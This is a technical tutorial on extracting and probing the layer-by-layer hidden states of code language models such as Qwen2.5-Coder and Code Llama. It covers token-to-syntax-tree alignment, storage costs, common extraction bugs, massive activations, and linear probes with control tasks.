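# Probing and visualising the internal representations of code language models, layer by layer

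## Hidden states in code models, and what probes and plots do with them

A code language model is a neural network trained on large collections of source code to complete, write or analyse programs. At each stage of its processing, the model computes a vector, which is a long list of numbers, for every small piece of a program. Researchers call these vectors hidden states. Anyone who has the model's weights can save the hidden states to disk, but people can't interpret a list of several thousand numbers by reading it. Researchers therefore use probes and plots. A probe is a small classifier trained on hidden states to predict some property of the code, such as the type of a variable. A plot reduces the same vectors to two dimensions and shows each one as a dot.

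### One function on its way through a model

Take a function of two lines:

```python
def add(x, y):
    return x + y
```

A tokenizer has to cut the text into tokens before a model can process it. The Qwen2.5-Coder models, which Alibaba released in 2024, use the same tokenizer as the general-purpose Qwen2.5 family. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), it has 151,643 regular tokens and uses byte-level byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by merging bytes that often appear next to each other. Common keywords such as `def` get their own token, a space is usually in the same token as the word after it, and the whole function comes to about eleven tokens.

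An embedding table then maps each token to a vector. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, each vector has 3,584 numbers (Hui, Yang et al., *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report*, 2024). A token's initial vector doesn't depend on its context, so the `y` in the parameter list and the `y` in the return statement start with identical vectors.

Next come 28 transformer blocks, each with two components. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. For each token it computes a set of weights over the tokens it may draw on, mixes transformed copies of their vectors in those proportions, and adds the result to the token's own vector. At the second `y`, for example, attention can bring in the fact that a plus sign stands just before it. The second component, a feed-forward network, works on each token separately and adds its result too. Nothing overwrites the old vector. If a(l, i) is what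 attention adds in block l at token i, and f(l, i) is what the feed-forward network adds, the new vector is

h(l, i) = h(l−1, i) + a(l, i) + f(l, i)

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Whatever one block adds stays in the sum unless a later block cancels it, so the vectors at neighbouring layers tend to be similar. The individual numbers in the vector have no fixed meaning, because one could rotate the whole space, and the weights to match, without changing the model's behaviour. This argument ignores the normalisation step that real models apply before each component, but it largely explains why probes and plots use directions and distances and seldom individual coordinates.

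After the last block, the model normalises the vector again and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. At the plus sign in `return x +`, a well-trained model should put much of its probability on `y`.

The hidden state h(l, i) is the model's vector for token i after layer l, where a layer means one whole block. Layer 0 is the token embedding and layer L is the output of the last block, so a model with L blocks has L + 1 hidden states for each token. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) uses this numbering. So does Hugging Face's Transformers, the most common software for the job, which returns one array for the embeddings and one more for each layer, according to its documentation. But *Visualizing LLM Latent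 Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) numbers the blocks from 0, so the output of its block 0 is layer 1 in the numbering above. "Layer 12" may therefore refer to different layers in different papers. For the two-line function, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B produces 29 vectors at each of eleven tokens, or 319 vectors containing about 1.1 million numbers.

Qwen2.5-Coder and Meta's Code Llama are both decoders. The 7-billion-parameter version of Code Llama has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. In a decoder, attention at token i can draw only on tokens 1 to i, because the model is trained to predict what comes next. The hidden state at the first `y` is therefore the same whether the function goes on to add or to subtract, and no probe could find the operator there. *CodeBERT* (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2020) introduced a model of the other main kind, an encoder,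 with 125 million parameters and 12 layers. Its attention runs in both directions, and one of its two training tasks was to recover a randomly masked 15% of the tokens from the text on either side. The vector at the first `y` can therefore reflect the whole body of the function. CodeBERT also places a special token in front of every input, and that token's final vector serves as a summary of the sequence.

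Fill-in-the-middle training partly makes up for a decoder's lack of access to later code. Hui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder on this task as well as on next-token prediction. The input gives the code before a gap, followed by the code after it, and the model then predicts the missing piece. At that point the decoder has context from both sides of the gap. The choice of read-out position, the token whose hidden state a researcher analyses, therefore affects the results.

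### Why code is a good subject

To find out whether a model's vectors reflect grammar, a researcher needs sentences with the grammar marked. For English, people do the marking, and they sometimes disagree. For code, software does it. Source code "can be unambiguously parsed", as Karmakar and Robbes (2023), in *INSPECT*, put it. A parser turns a program into an abstract syntax tree (AST), in which each node stands for a construct of the language. With the node names of Python's *ast* module, and some detail left out, the tree of the example is this:

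```
FunctionDef  add
  arguments
    arg  x
    arg  y
  Return
    BinOp
      Name  x
      Add
      Name  y
```

The tree has no brackets, comma or colon because its shape expresses what they did. Expression and statement nodes record their line and byte position in the source, so a script can match them to tokens. The first `y` is an `arg`, a parameter, and the second is a `Name`, a variable in use, so the same token has two labels. At layer 0 of Qwen2.5-Coder, the two vectors for `y` are identical, so no classifier can separate them. If a classifier can separate them at layer 5, the blocks in between must have added information that distinguishes the two roles.

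Types give labels of the same quality. *TypeProbe* (Gorgone and Carcassi, 2026) used a generator to produce 90,000 programs in Java and the same programs in Python, both with and without type annotations. Because the generator chose the types, it could label each example without error. It also drew names and constants at random, separately for each set, so that a probe could not rely on naming habits such as calling strings `name`. For a harder test, the researchers gave variables misleading names, so an integer might have the name of another type.

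Labels for correctness are a little less reliable than a parser's labels, which are exact. Ribeiro and colleagues use two benchmarks, HumanEval with 164 problems and BigCodeBench with 1,140, and count a program as correct if it passes the benchmark's tests. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, considers code a particularly clean field because no human has to judge the answer. Passing is strong evidence that a program is correct, but tests can miss a bug, and Ribeiro and colleagues rightly call them a proxy for correctness.

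A second advantage of code, which may matter more, is that a programmer can rewrite a program without changing what it does, then run both versions to check. A paraphrase of an English sentence can't be checked this way. In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of short Python programs, one with a `for` loop and the other with the same steps written out in sequence, and ran every program to verify its answer. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) compares the vectors of programs before and after their variables are renamed. Ribeiro and colleagues also do the opposite, making 20 kinds of small edit meant to break a correct program, such as changing a plus to a minus. Together, the two sorts of edit let a researcher vary a program's text and behaviour almost independently. If a hidden state changes a lot when only the variable names change,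 it holds a good deal of information about names.

### What a probe does and what a reduction does

A probe tests whether a property can be predicted from the hidden states at a given layer. The researcher collects labelled programs, runs them through the model with its weights frozen, and saves one hidden state per example at layer l. The researcher then trains a simple classifier on some of these vectors and tests it on the rest. The classifier is usually linear, of the form softmax(W h + b), where h is the hidden state and W and b are learned. Gorgone and Carcassi, for instance, distinguish eight types, so on Code Llama their W has eight rows of 4,096 weights, and guessing would be right one time in eight. The probe receives only the vector, not the source text. If it predicts the test labels well above chance, the property is decodable at that layer, and repeating the procedure at every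 layer gives a curve of decodability over depth. A property can be decodable without the model using it. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Chen and colleagues found that a probe could recover a program's answer an average of 10.7 layers before the model's own remaining layers could decode it from the hidden state. This average includes only the programs where both succeeded.

Dimensionality reduction places hidden states, each thousands of numbers long, in the plane without using labels. Principal component analysis (PCA) projects the vectors onto the directions in which they vary most. The nonlinear methods t-SNE and UMAP try to keep neighbouring vectors close together. Researchers then colour the points by type, programming language or any other recorded property, and look for groups. Ning and colleagues did this with two general language models, GPT-2 and LLaMA, and saw the outputs of attention separate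 from those of the feed-forward networks in the middle layers, though neither PCA nor UMAP used labels to distinguish them. The reduction always loses some information. For example, 3,585 points can all be the same distance from one another in a space of 3,584 dimensions, but only three can in the plane.

A linear probe and a PCA plot can show different structure in the same layer, even when both work correctly. The probe can use a direction along which the vectors hardly vary, if it separates the labels, but the plot will leave that direction out. The points in a plot may also form clear groups that match none of the labelled properties.

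### Where the method comes from, and which models it reaches

According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), probing began in natural language research in the mid-2010s and has since become one of the most widely used tools for studying the inner workings of neural networks. Layer-by-layer probing with linear classifiers goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which studied image classifiers and compared probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once. In one of these classifiers, ResNet-50, the probes' error fell almost without interruption, from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block.

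A linear probe can score higher on a deeper layer even though, by the data processing inequality, a layer cannot contain more information about the input than the layer it is computed from. Alain and Bengio explain that the probe measures how accessible the information is. They compare a printed photograph of a lion with the raw bytes of an image file. The bytes hold more information, but a person could recognise a lion only from the photograph. In a transformer, the inequality applies to all the hidden states of a layer taken together. The hidden state of a single token can gain information with depth, because attention brings it in from other tokens. Alain and Bengio also probed an untrained network on handwritten digits and found that its random layers alone cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%, so a good score does not prove that the network learned the property in training.

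*What do pre-trained code models know about code?* (Karmakar and Robbes, 2021) was the first study devoted to probing code models. Feng and colleagues had used the word "probing" a year earlier, but for a test in which CodeBERT, with its weights fixed, picked the right token for a masked position and no classifier was trained. Karmakar and Robbes used 10,000 Java samples for each of four tasks, which were naming a token's AST node type, predicting a method's length, predicting its cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through the code), and spotting misspelled type names. They compared three code models with BERT, which was trained only on English text, and BERT came surprisingly close on several tasks. Their *INSPECT* study expanded the comparison to 15 tasks and eight code models.

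Researchers have to run a model and copy out its vectors to probe or plot them, which they can't do through a chat window, so the published studies rely on models with open weights, and mostly on small ones. Ribeiro and colleagues used four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Di Cicco one of 4 billion, and Gorgone and Carcassi one of 1.1 and one of 7 billion. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* is an exception. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) lists a larger open model, Qwen3-Coder, with 480 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, its weights alone take up 960 gigabytes, while Gorgone and Carcassi did all their work on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The makers of the strongest systems of 2026 keep the weights private, so outside researchers cannot check whether a curve measured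 on a 7-billion-parameter model has the same shape in those systems.

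## Extracting hidden states from chosen layers and tokens

To extract hidden states, a researcher runs a program through the model once and copies the vectors the study needs. The code is short, but deciding which layers and tokens to read is hard, and mistakes are hard to notice because a vector from the wrong place has the same shape as the right one and triggers no error message.

### The procedure

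The researcher first puts the same prompt text, including any instruction, around every program so that differences between the vectors come from the programs. The tokenizer then converts the text into token IDs and records which characters each token covers. The model processes the tokens in a single forward pass with gradient tracking switched off, since gradients are needed only for training and tracking them uses extra memory. During that pass, the script copies the hidden states at the chosen layers and tokens, then saves them with the metadata needed to interpret them.

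```
model.eval()                                  # switch off dropout
for each program p:
    text       = wrap(p)                      # same wrapper every time
    ids, spans = tokenise(text)
    i          = read_out_position(ids, spans)
    print(decode(ids[i]))                     # is this the intended token?
    with no_gradients:
        out = model(ids, output_hidden_states=True)
    for l in 0 .. L:
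        H[l] = out.hidden_states[l][0, i]     # [example in batch, token]
    save(H, label, text, i, ids[i], spans[i], model_version)
```

One pass is enough even if the model wrote the program itself. In a decoder, later tokens can't affect earlier hidden states, so replaying the finished text should give the same vectors that the model computed while writing. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Klassert, 2026), a master's thesis on predicting from hidden states whether generated code is correct, relies on this. Klassert generated the programs with a fast engine called vLLM, then replayed them in Hugging Face's Transformers library because vLLM did not expose the hidden states. The two tools gave slightly but significantly different token probabilities, so the replayed vectors are only a close approximation. Replaying also let Klassert extract vectors at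 other tokens from the saved text without generating anything again.

The simplest tool is the setting `output_hidden_states=True`, which, according to Hugging Face, returns arrays of shape batch size by sequence length by hidden size. These arrays contain the residual stream between blocks, but not the values computed inside them. To get those, researchers use forward hooks, which are functions that PyTorch runs whenever a chosen part of the network finishes its computation. TransformerLens, a library for interpretability research, wraps these hooks and names every hook position. According to TransformerLens' *The Hook System*, `run_with_cache` runs the model and returns all the named vectors, and `names_filter` limits the cache to chosen ones. The names depend on the version. The residual stream after block 5 is `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` in the older interface and `blocks.5.hook_out` in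 the newer one, unless the user turns on a compatibility mode.

### Six places to read in every block

Ning and colleagues recorded the following six vectors per token in each block of GPT-2 and LLaMA. As in the previous section, a(l, i) is the output of attention and f(l, i) is the output of the feed-forward network.

| Point | What it is | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normalised input to attention | norm(h(l−1, i)) |
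| 2 | Output of attention | a(l, i) |
| 3 | Stream after attention | h(l−1, i) + a(l, i) |
| 4 | Normalised input to the feed-forward network | norm(point 3) |
| 5 | Output of the feed-forward network | f(l, i) |
| 6 | Stream after the whole block | h(l, i) |

Ning and colleagues call points 3 and 6 "post-add" and the other four "pre-add". The distinction affects what a probe's score means. Suppose that block 3 writes a variable's type into the stream and no later block changes it. A probe at point 6 of block 20 will still find the type, although block 20 did not add it. A probe at point 2 or 5 of block 20 receives only what that component added, so it should not find the type there. Most layer-wise studies of code models read point 6, which measures what has accumulated up to a given depth. Researchers need points 2 and 5 to find out which component contributed a property.

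Points 1 and 4 have lost the length of the vector. Llama and Qwen models use a normalisation called RMSNorm, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write, without its learned scale, as

RMSNorm(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖

where d is the number of entries in h and ‖h‖ is its length. Every vector comes out with length √d, about 51 for a model with 2,560 entries, and only its direction survives. The learned scale then stretches some coordinates more than others.

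The same operation follows the last block, and tools differ in whether they return that block's output before or after it. In the Transformers library's implementations of Llama and Qwen, the last array returned has been through this final normalisation, while the earlier ones are raw. TransformerLens stores the two versions under separate names. Modular, which makes software for running models, also offers them as separate options, `ALL` and `ALL_NORMALIZED`. The choice affects any graph of vector length against depth. Ning and colleagues found that the average length jumps in the last block of both their models and drops again after the final normalisation. A researcher who mixes the two versions may mistake the change at the last layer for something the model learned. Using a hook to take the last block's raw output avoids this, as does leaving that layer out of comparisons of length.

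### Choosing the token

In decoders, hidden states are usually read from the last token, because it is the only position that can attend to the entire input. If every prompt ends in the same token, layer 0 also provides a check. The last-token vectors there are all identical, so a probe can do no better than chance, and any information it decodes at later layers must have come from the context.

The model predicts token i + 1 from the hidden state at token i, so the state in which it chose a function name is found at the token before that name. Gorgone and Carcassi removed part of a function's name at a call and read the hidden state at the fill-in-the-middle marker, where the model must supply the missing piece. The marker has the same role in every program, regardless of length, which makes the vectors easy to compare.

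Averaging over tokens is the main alternative to using the last token. Ribeiro and colleagues compare the last token with the mean over all tokens of the response and find that neither is always better. An average doesn't depend on what the final token happens to be. But it mixes hidden states computed from very different amounts of code, and if only one token carries a property, averaging divides that signal by the number of tokens.

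To study a single variable, a researcher extracts the hidden states at that variable's tokens, and a long name usually has several. If the tokenizer splits `string` into `str` and `ing`, the researcher can use the hidden state at the first token, the one at the last token, or the mean of both. In a decoder, the last token is the better choice for questions about the name, because the hidden state at `str` is the same whether the next token is `ing` (`string`) or `ide` (`stride`). The choice matters less in an encoder such as CodeBERT, where each token can also attend to the tokens after it.

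### Matching syntax-tree nodes to tokens

A parser labels AST nodes, so a script has to match the nodes to tokens by their positions in the source. In the example function from the previous section, the last `y` is character 30, counting from zero and including the line break and the four spaces of indentation, so the parser gives its node the span from 30 up to but not including 31. The tokenizer also gives each token a span, and the script assigns each node the tokens that fall within the node's span.

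*Evaluating and Explaining Large Language Models for Code Using Syntactic Structures* (2023) gives an example of how tokens map to the nodes of a syntax tree. In a parameter list with two names, `string` and `character`, the node for the opening bracket gets one token, and the identifier node next to it gets two, `str` and `ing`. Their parent node, which stands for the whole parameter list, gets these three tokens plus the comma, `char`, `acter` and the closing bracket. A leaf of the tree therefore corresponds to one or more tokens, and an inner node to a whole stretch of code.

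That rule accepts only tokens that lie inside the node's range, which can fail with byte-level tokenizers. The last `y` usually shares a token with the space before it, so its token covers characters 29 and 30 and starts before the node. The fix is to accept any overlap, so that token [a, b) belongs to node [s, e) if a < e and b > s. But if the tokenizer merges an opening bracket with the name after it, the single token `(x` overlaps two leaves, and the researcher must either pick one label or drop the token.

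How often this happens depends on the tokenizer and can be measured in advance. *TokEval* (Meister, 2026) counts a leaf as fully aligned if its start and end both fall on token boundaries. It reports the share of aligned leaves for 15 programming languages, separately for identifiers, keywords, operators and so on, as well as the share of identifiers that take more than one token. If few operators are aligned, for example, a study of operators on that model will use tokens that also contain other text.

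Misalignment between tokens and grammar can also change a model's output. *TokDrift* (2025) tested nine code models on bug fixing, summarisation and translation, and found that this misalignment affected all of them. Using larger models did not solve the problem. Two copies of a program that differ only in spacing have the same syntax tree but may have different tokens and hidden states. Running all programs through one code formatter before extraction removes this source of variation.

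Positions can also be mismatched because Python's parser counts columns in bytes, while tokenizers generally count characters. The two counts agree on plain English text, but an accented letter, such as the last one in `"café"`, takes two bytes, so they differ for everything after it on the line.

### One position, several, or the whole sequence

The model computes a vector for every token in a program, so Klassert tested whether using more than one token's vector helps. Four open models, the smallest with 20 to 30 billion parameters, generated ten answers to each of 1,055 algorithmic problems from LiveCodeBench and to each of BigCodeBench's library-based tasks. The benchmarks' tests labelled each program as correct or incorrect. Klassert took all vectors from the final layer and kept all ten answers to a problem together in either the training or the test data, so that a classifier could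 not benefit from training on near-copies of test programs.

The thesis compares three kinds of input: the hidden state at a single token, two such vectors joined end to end, and a sequence of vectors. The single tokens were the first and last of the response and the first and last of the code within it. For single vectors and pairs, Klassert used XGBoost, a classifier that combines many small decision trees. For sequences, Klassert used an LSTM, a network that processes vectors in order and keeps a running summary. Its input was either every token from the start of the code or only the tokens at line ends plus the final token. The scores are AUROC values, the probability that the classifier ranks a random correct program above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance.

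| Benchmark and model | Best single token | Best pair | Whole sequence | Line ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench: Qwen3-Coder | 0.903 | 0.903 | 0.890 | 0.882 |
| LiveCodeBench: GPT-OSS-20B | 0.861 | 0.867 | 0.851 | 0.850 |
| LiveCodeBench: Nemotron-3-Nano | 0.891 | 0.899 | 0.785 | 0.778 |
| LiveCodeBench: Olmo 3.1 | 0.854 | 0.859 | 0.814 | 0.801 |
| BigCodeBench: Qwen3-Coder | 0.684 | 0.684 | 0.652 | 0.671 |
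| BigCodeBench: GPT-OSS-20B | 0.653 | 0.657 | 0.652 | 0.659 |
| BigCodeBench: Nemotron-3-Nano | 0.641 | 0.641 | 0.642 | 0.669 |
| BigCodeBench: Olmo 3.1 | 0.731 | 0.726 | 0.724 | 0.745 |

Adding a second token improves the score by less than 0.01 in every case. Using the whole sequence beats the best single token in only one of eight cases, by about 0.001, and scores more than 0.10 lower for Nemotron on LiveCodeBench. Line-end tokens do better on BigCodeBench, where they beat the best single token for three of the four models. Klassert also tried keeping only the tokens at which the model had been uncertain, on the theory that mistakes start there. For Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench, this scored 0.877, compared with 0.896 for keeping only the tokens at which the model had been confident and 0.903 for the single token.

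Klassert's explanation is that neighbouring hidden states are highly correlated, so a longer input adds mostly repetition and noise. Consistent with this, the classifier for Qwen3-Coder still reached 0.820 when it used only one randomly chosen position from the start of the code onwards, so most tokens carry much of the signal.

The other positions may still hold extra information, even though the LSTM did worse. For Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench, it had only about 5,700 programs to learn from, each a long series of 2,048-entry vectors, so it could easily have overfit. I would also be wary of applying the result to other properties, because correctness belongs to the whole program, whereas a variable's type may be readable only near that variable.

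### How much space the vectors take

The configuration file that Qwen, Alibaba's model group, publishes for its small model Qwen3-4B lists 36 layers and a hidden size of 2,560. With the embeddings there are 37 hidden states per token. At two bytes per number, one token takes

37 × 2,560 × 2 = 189,440 bytes,

or about 189 kB. A study that reads 444 prompts at one token each needs 444 times as much, about 84 MB, which fits easily in a laptop's memory. If the same prompts are 500 tokens long and the researcher keeps every token, the total rises to 42 GB. An average over tokens costs no more than a single token, provided that the script computes it before saving.

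Saving all six points in each block multiplies the storage again, to about 1.1 MB per token for Qwen3-4B. Ning and colleagues ran 64 passages of 2,048 tokens through a LLaMA model with 32 blocks and vectors of 4,096 numbers. At two bytes per number, all six points would fill roughly 206 GB. They used PCA to cut each vector to 512 numbers before plotting, which reduces this to about 26 GB, but used the full vectors to measure lengths. The full vectors are also worth keeping for training probes later.

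Many models compute in bfloat16, a two-byte format that NumPy doesn't support, so scripts often convert the hidden states to four-byte numbers, which doubles the storage. Converting to float16, the other common two-byte format, keeps the files small but turns any value above 65,504 into infinity.

### Errors that produce plausible vectors

Padding causes problems when a script processes several programs at once. The programs in a batch must have equal length, so the tokenizer fills up the shorter ones with a meaningless padding token. If the padding is on the right, the "last token" of every program except the longest is padding. This typically produces a group of nearly identical vectors from short programs, which can be mistaken for a real finding in a plot. Averages are less affected, though padding dilutes those of short programs more than those of long ones. In LM-Polygraph, a library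 for measuring models' uncertainty, the `lm_polygraph.stat_calculators.embeddings` module has an `ignore_padding` setting that is on by default. Klassert avoided the issue by running one program at a time, which was slower.

An off-by-one error in the layer index is harder to notice because the resulting curve looks normal, only shifted. In TransformerLens, `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` is the output of the sixth block, so it corresponds to entry 6 of the Transformers library's output and to layer 6 in the numbering used here. The TransformerLens documentation, in *transformer lens.ActivationCache*, calls keeping track of indexes the "biggest footgun and source of bugs" in that code. Models like Llama and Qwen add no position information to their embeddings, so the two `y` tokens of the example function must have identical vectors at layer 0. If they differ, the script is reading a later layer.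 The token index can also be off by one. Llama's tokenizer puts a start marker before the text, so positions computed without the marker are all one too low.

Leaving out the chat template gives no warning either. Developers train instruction-tuned models on conversations in which special markers separate the user's turn from the model's. Without those markers, the model may treat the prompt as a document to continue, and the last token is the end of the program instead of the marker that opens the model's turn. Letting the model generate a few lines can reveal the problem. If it continues writing the question, the template is probably missing. The code from an earlier study by Ribeiro and colleagues joined the parts of the prompt into a plain string, while their 2026 study builds the prompt in a structured way and uses the chat template for its simplest prompt. The later study didn't vary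 the template, so its results don't show how much the change mattered.

### Very long vectors at the first token

In the middle layers of many decoders, the first token's vector has a far larger norm than any other, because a few of its entries, called massive activations, may be several orders of magnitude above normal. Ning and colleagues fed each token in LLaMA's vocabulary to the model on its own and found that nearly all of them, not just the start marker, produce such a vector in first position. Sun and colleagues found the same for at least 98.4% of the vocabulary in each of seven Llama and Qwen models. Most of the exceptions are rare characters that the models were hardly trained on.

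Ning and colleagues were puzzled that LLaMA could recognise the first position, because its position encoding conveys only the distance between tokens. Sun and colleagues attribute this ability to the first token having no earlier tokens to attend to. Attention therefore applies the same fixed linear map to it in every prompt. This map turns the token's vector towards a direction that an early feed-forward network greatly amplifies. Researchers still disagree about the details. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the trigger to a single entry in the input of that feed-forward network. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that the large values appear abruptly, within one layer.

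When extracting hidden states, where the rise and fall occur matters more than why. In Qwen2.5-7B, Sun and colleagues locate the rise in the feed-forward networks of layers 4 and 5 and the fall in layers 27 and 28 of 28. (They count attention and feed-forward networks as separate blocks, so their block 8 is the second half of layer 4.) Checking only the first or last layer would miss the problem.

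Suppose that a program has 100 tokens and the first token's vector is 100 times as long as each of the others. That vector then accounts for about 99% of the total squared length, and a PCA plot of the tokens will show one distant point and a tight cluster. The first token also contributes at least half of an average over the tokens. This contribution shrinks as the program grows, so the averages of different programs will differ mainly by program length, and a probe may pick up that difference.

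Scaling every vector to length 1 stops the outlier from dominating, but it doesn't make the first token useful. Sun and colleagues found that, after the amplification, such vectors point in almost the same direction whatever the token, with cosine similarities close to 1. It is safer to drop the first token, as Ning and colleagues do in most of their plots. Some full stops and newlines develop the same large values, which matters for code, where every line ends in a newline. Klassert's line-end vectors probably lack these values because they came from the final layer.

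Not every architecture behaves this way. When Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an extra normalisation after each component, its largest value fell from 3,818 to 520, and its predictions were no worse. Plotting vector length against token position once for each new model therefore helps in deciding what to leave out.

### A marker split into four tokens

Extraction can go wrong unnoticed, as Gorgone and Carcassi found in their own work. A fill-in-the-middle marker should be a single special token with an embedding learned for this purpose. In their first experiments on Code Llama, the tokenizer treated the marker as ordinary text and split it into four tokens. The model therefore received no signal that there was a gap to fill, and the probe read its vector at a fragment of punctuation or text.

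The fault wasn't visible in the output. The researchers found it after reviewers suggested that tokenisation might be distorting the comparison between the study's two models. Correcting it raised the probes' accuracy on Code Llama, though the researchers don't say by how much, and all the published results use the corrected version. A model can therefore appear to encode types less clearly than another just because its marker was tokenised incorrectly. A one-line check can catch this by tokenising the marker by itself and stopping the script unless the result is exactly one token, with the ID given in the model's documentation.

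## Training a probe at every layer and controlling for chance and shortcuts

Training a probe on saved hidden states and their labels takes a few lines of code, but interpreting its score is harder. A probe can score well because it memorised something about the examples, or because the label correlates with a simpler property such as program length.

### Fitting a linear probe

At each layer l, the researcher fits a separate linear probe,

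p = softmax(W h(l, i) + b)

where p contains one probability per class. Training looks for the W and b that minimise

loss = −(1/n) Σ log p(correct class) + (λ/2) ‖W‖²

The first term is the cross-entropy averaged over the n training examples. It is large when the probe gives the correct class a low probability. The second term penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of this penalty.

In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use the two-class version of this loss and explain why it needs the penalty. If some boundary separates the training examples perfectly, multiplying all the weights by ten makes every prediction more confident and lowers the cross-entropy. Multiplying by ten again lowers it further, so there is no minimum and the weights grow until the optimiser stops. With the penalty, the best weights are finite. They tuned λ separately for each layer on six models and six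 text datasets. At the best layer, tuning gave an average of 3.1 percentage points more accuracy than a fixed, weak penalty. It also made the learned direction more stable. When they retrained the probes after dropping a random 20% of the examples, the median similarity between the resulting directions was 0.90 with tuning and 0.81 without.

Before fitting the probe, Gao and colleagues standardise each entry of the hidden state by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise a few entries with very large values would dominate the fit. They compute both statistics from the training data alone, because using all the data would leak information about the test examples. Gorgone and Carcassi skip the standardisation and train for 20 epochs with a fixed weight decay of 0.01. Differences like these make it risky to compare scores across studies.

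The researcher splits the examples into three sets, fitting W and b on the training set, choosing λ and any other settings on the validation set, and reporting the score on the test set. When examples are scarce, cross-validation makes better use of them. The researcher divides the data into, say, five folds, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each fold has been the test set once.

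### What a nonlinear probe adds

The usual nonlinear probe is a small neural network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) with one hidden layer:

p = softmax(W₂ g(W₁ h))

where g replaces negative numbers with zero. It can detect combinations that a linear probe can't. Suppose that one direction in the hidden state records whether a variable is a parameter, and another records whether the function reassigns it. A linear probe can predict either fact, but it can't predict whether exactly one of them is true. The four cases lie at the corners of a square, the two that count as "exactly one" are diagonally opposite, and no straight line separates them from the other two. An MLP solves this easily.

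But then it is unclear whether the code model or the probe combined the two facts. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if the vectors preserve all the information in the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task. For example, a large probe trained on the token embeddings (layer 0) of whole programs could learn to parse the programs, although the model has done no parsing at that layer. For this reason, Karmakar and Robbes used linear probes in their study of code models.

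A linear probe is better suited to most layer-wise studies, which try to measure how far the model has already computed the property. The most complex probe gives the closest estimate of how much information the vectors contain, and the review *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes an argument that this makes it the best probe.

### A linear boundary fits any labels when the points are few

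Di Cicco's study of code correctness, the worked example below, has 444 hidden states of 2,560 numbers each. A linear probe fits the pass and fail labels exactly if its weight vector w gives w · h = +1 for every hidden state h labelled pass and −1 for every one labelled fail. That makes 444 equations with 2,560 unknowns. If the hidden states are linearly independent, the equations have a solution for any labels, even ones assigned by coin flip. A training accuracy of 100% is therefore no evidence that the hidden states contain anything about correctness.

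A theorem that Thomas Cover proved in 1965 gives the exact count. Take N points in n dimensions in general position, which means that no n or fewer of them are linearly dependent. As *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) writes it, the number of two-class labellings that a flat boundary can separate is

C(N, n) = 2 Σ (N−1 choose k), summed over k from 0 to n−1

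When N is no larger than n, the sum runs over every possible k and equals 2^(N−1), so C is 2^N, the number of all labellings. The share of labellings that the probe can fit falls to one half at N = 2n, here 5,120 points, and drops quickly after that. With 4,000 examples, a probe of this size could still fit almost any random labels. Real hidden states lie close to a smaller subspace, so fitting random labels may take very large weights, which the penalty discourages. The penalty makes memorising harder but doesn't prevent it, so the probe has to be scored on examples it didn't train on.

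### Control tasks and selectivity

Testing on held-out examples doesn't entirely rule out memorisation, because the same tokens appear in the training and held-out sets. A probe for syntax-tree labels could learn to map the token `range` to the label it usually had in training. It would then score well on new programs even if the hidden state contained no information about the token's role.

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how well a probe can memorise labels. They give each distinct word a random label from the real task's label set, and the word keeps that label in both the training and test data. The labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

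They tried this on English part-of-speech tagging with 45 labels, using vectors from the first layer of ELMo, an older language model built from recurrent networks.

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP is 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task and more than 20 points better at memorising random labels. Dropout, the most popular way to limit such probes, didn't help, and the large MLP's selectivity with dropout was 4.1. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units worked much better and barely reduced accuracy.

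Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that the probe uses it to guess the part of speech. Similarly, if the accuracy of a probe for syntax-tree labels peaks in an early layer of a code model, the reason may be that the tokens are still easy to recognise there.

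The range of selectivity depends on the number of classes. With Gorgone and Carcassi's eight types, chance is 12.5%, so if the control probe performs at chance, selectivity ranges from −12.5 for a probe that is always wrong to 87.5 for a perfect one. In their two-class task, the maximum is 50. A selectivity of 47 therefore means 97% accuracy with two classes and about 60% with eight.

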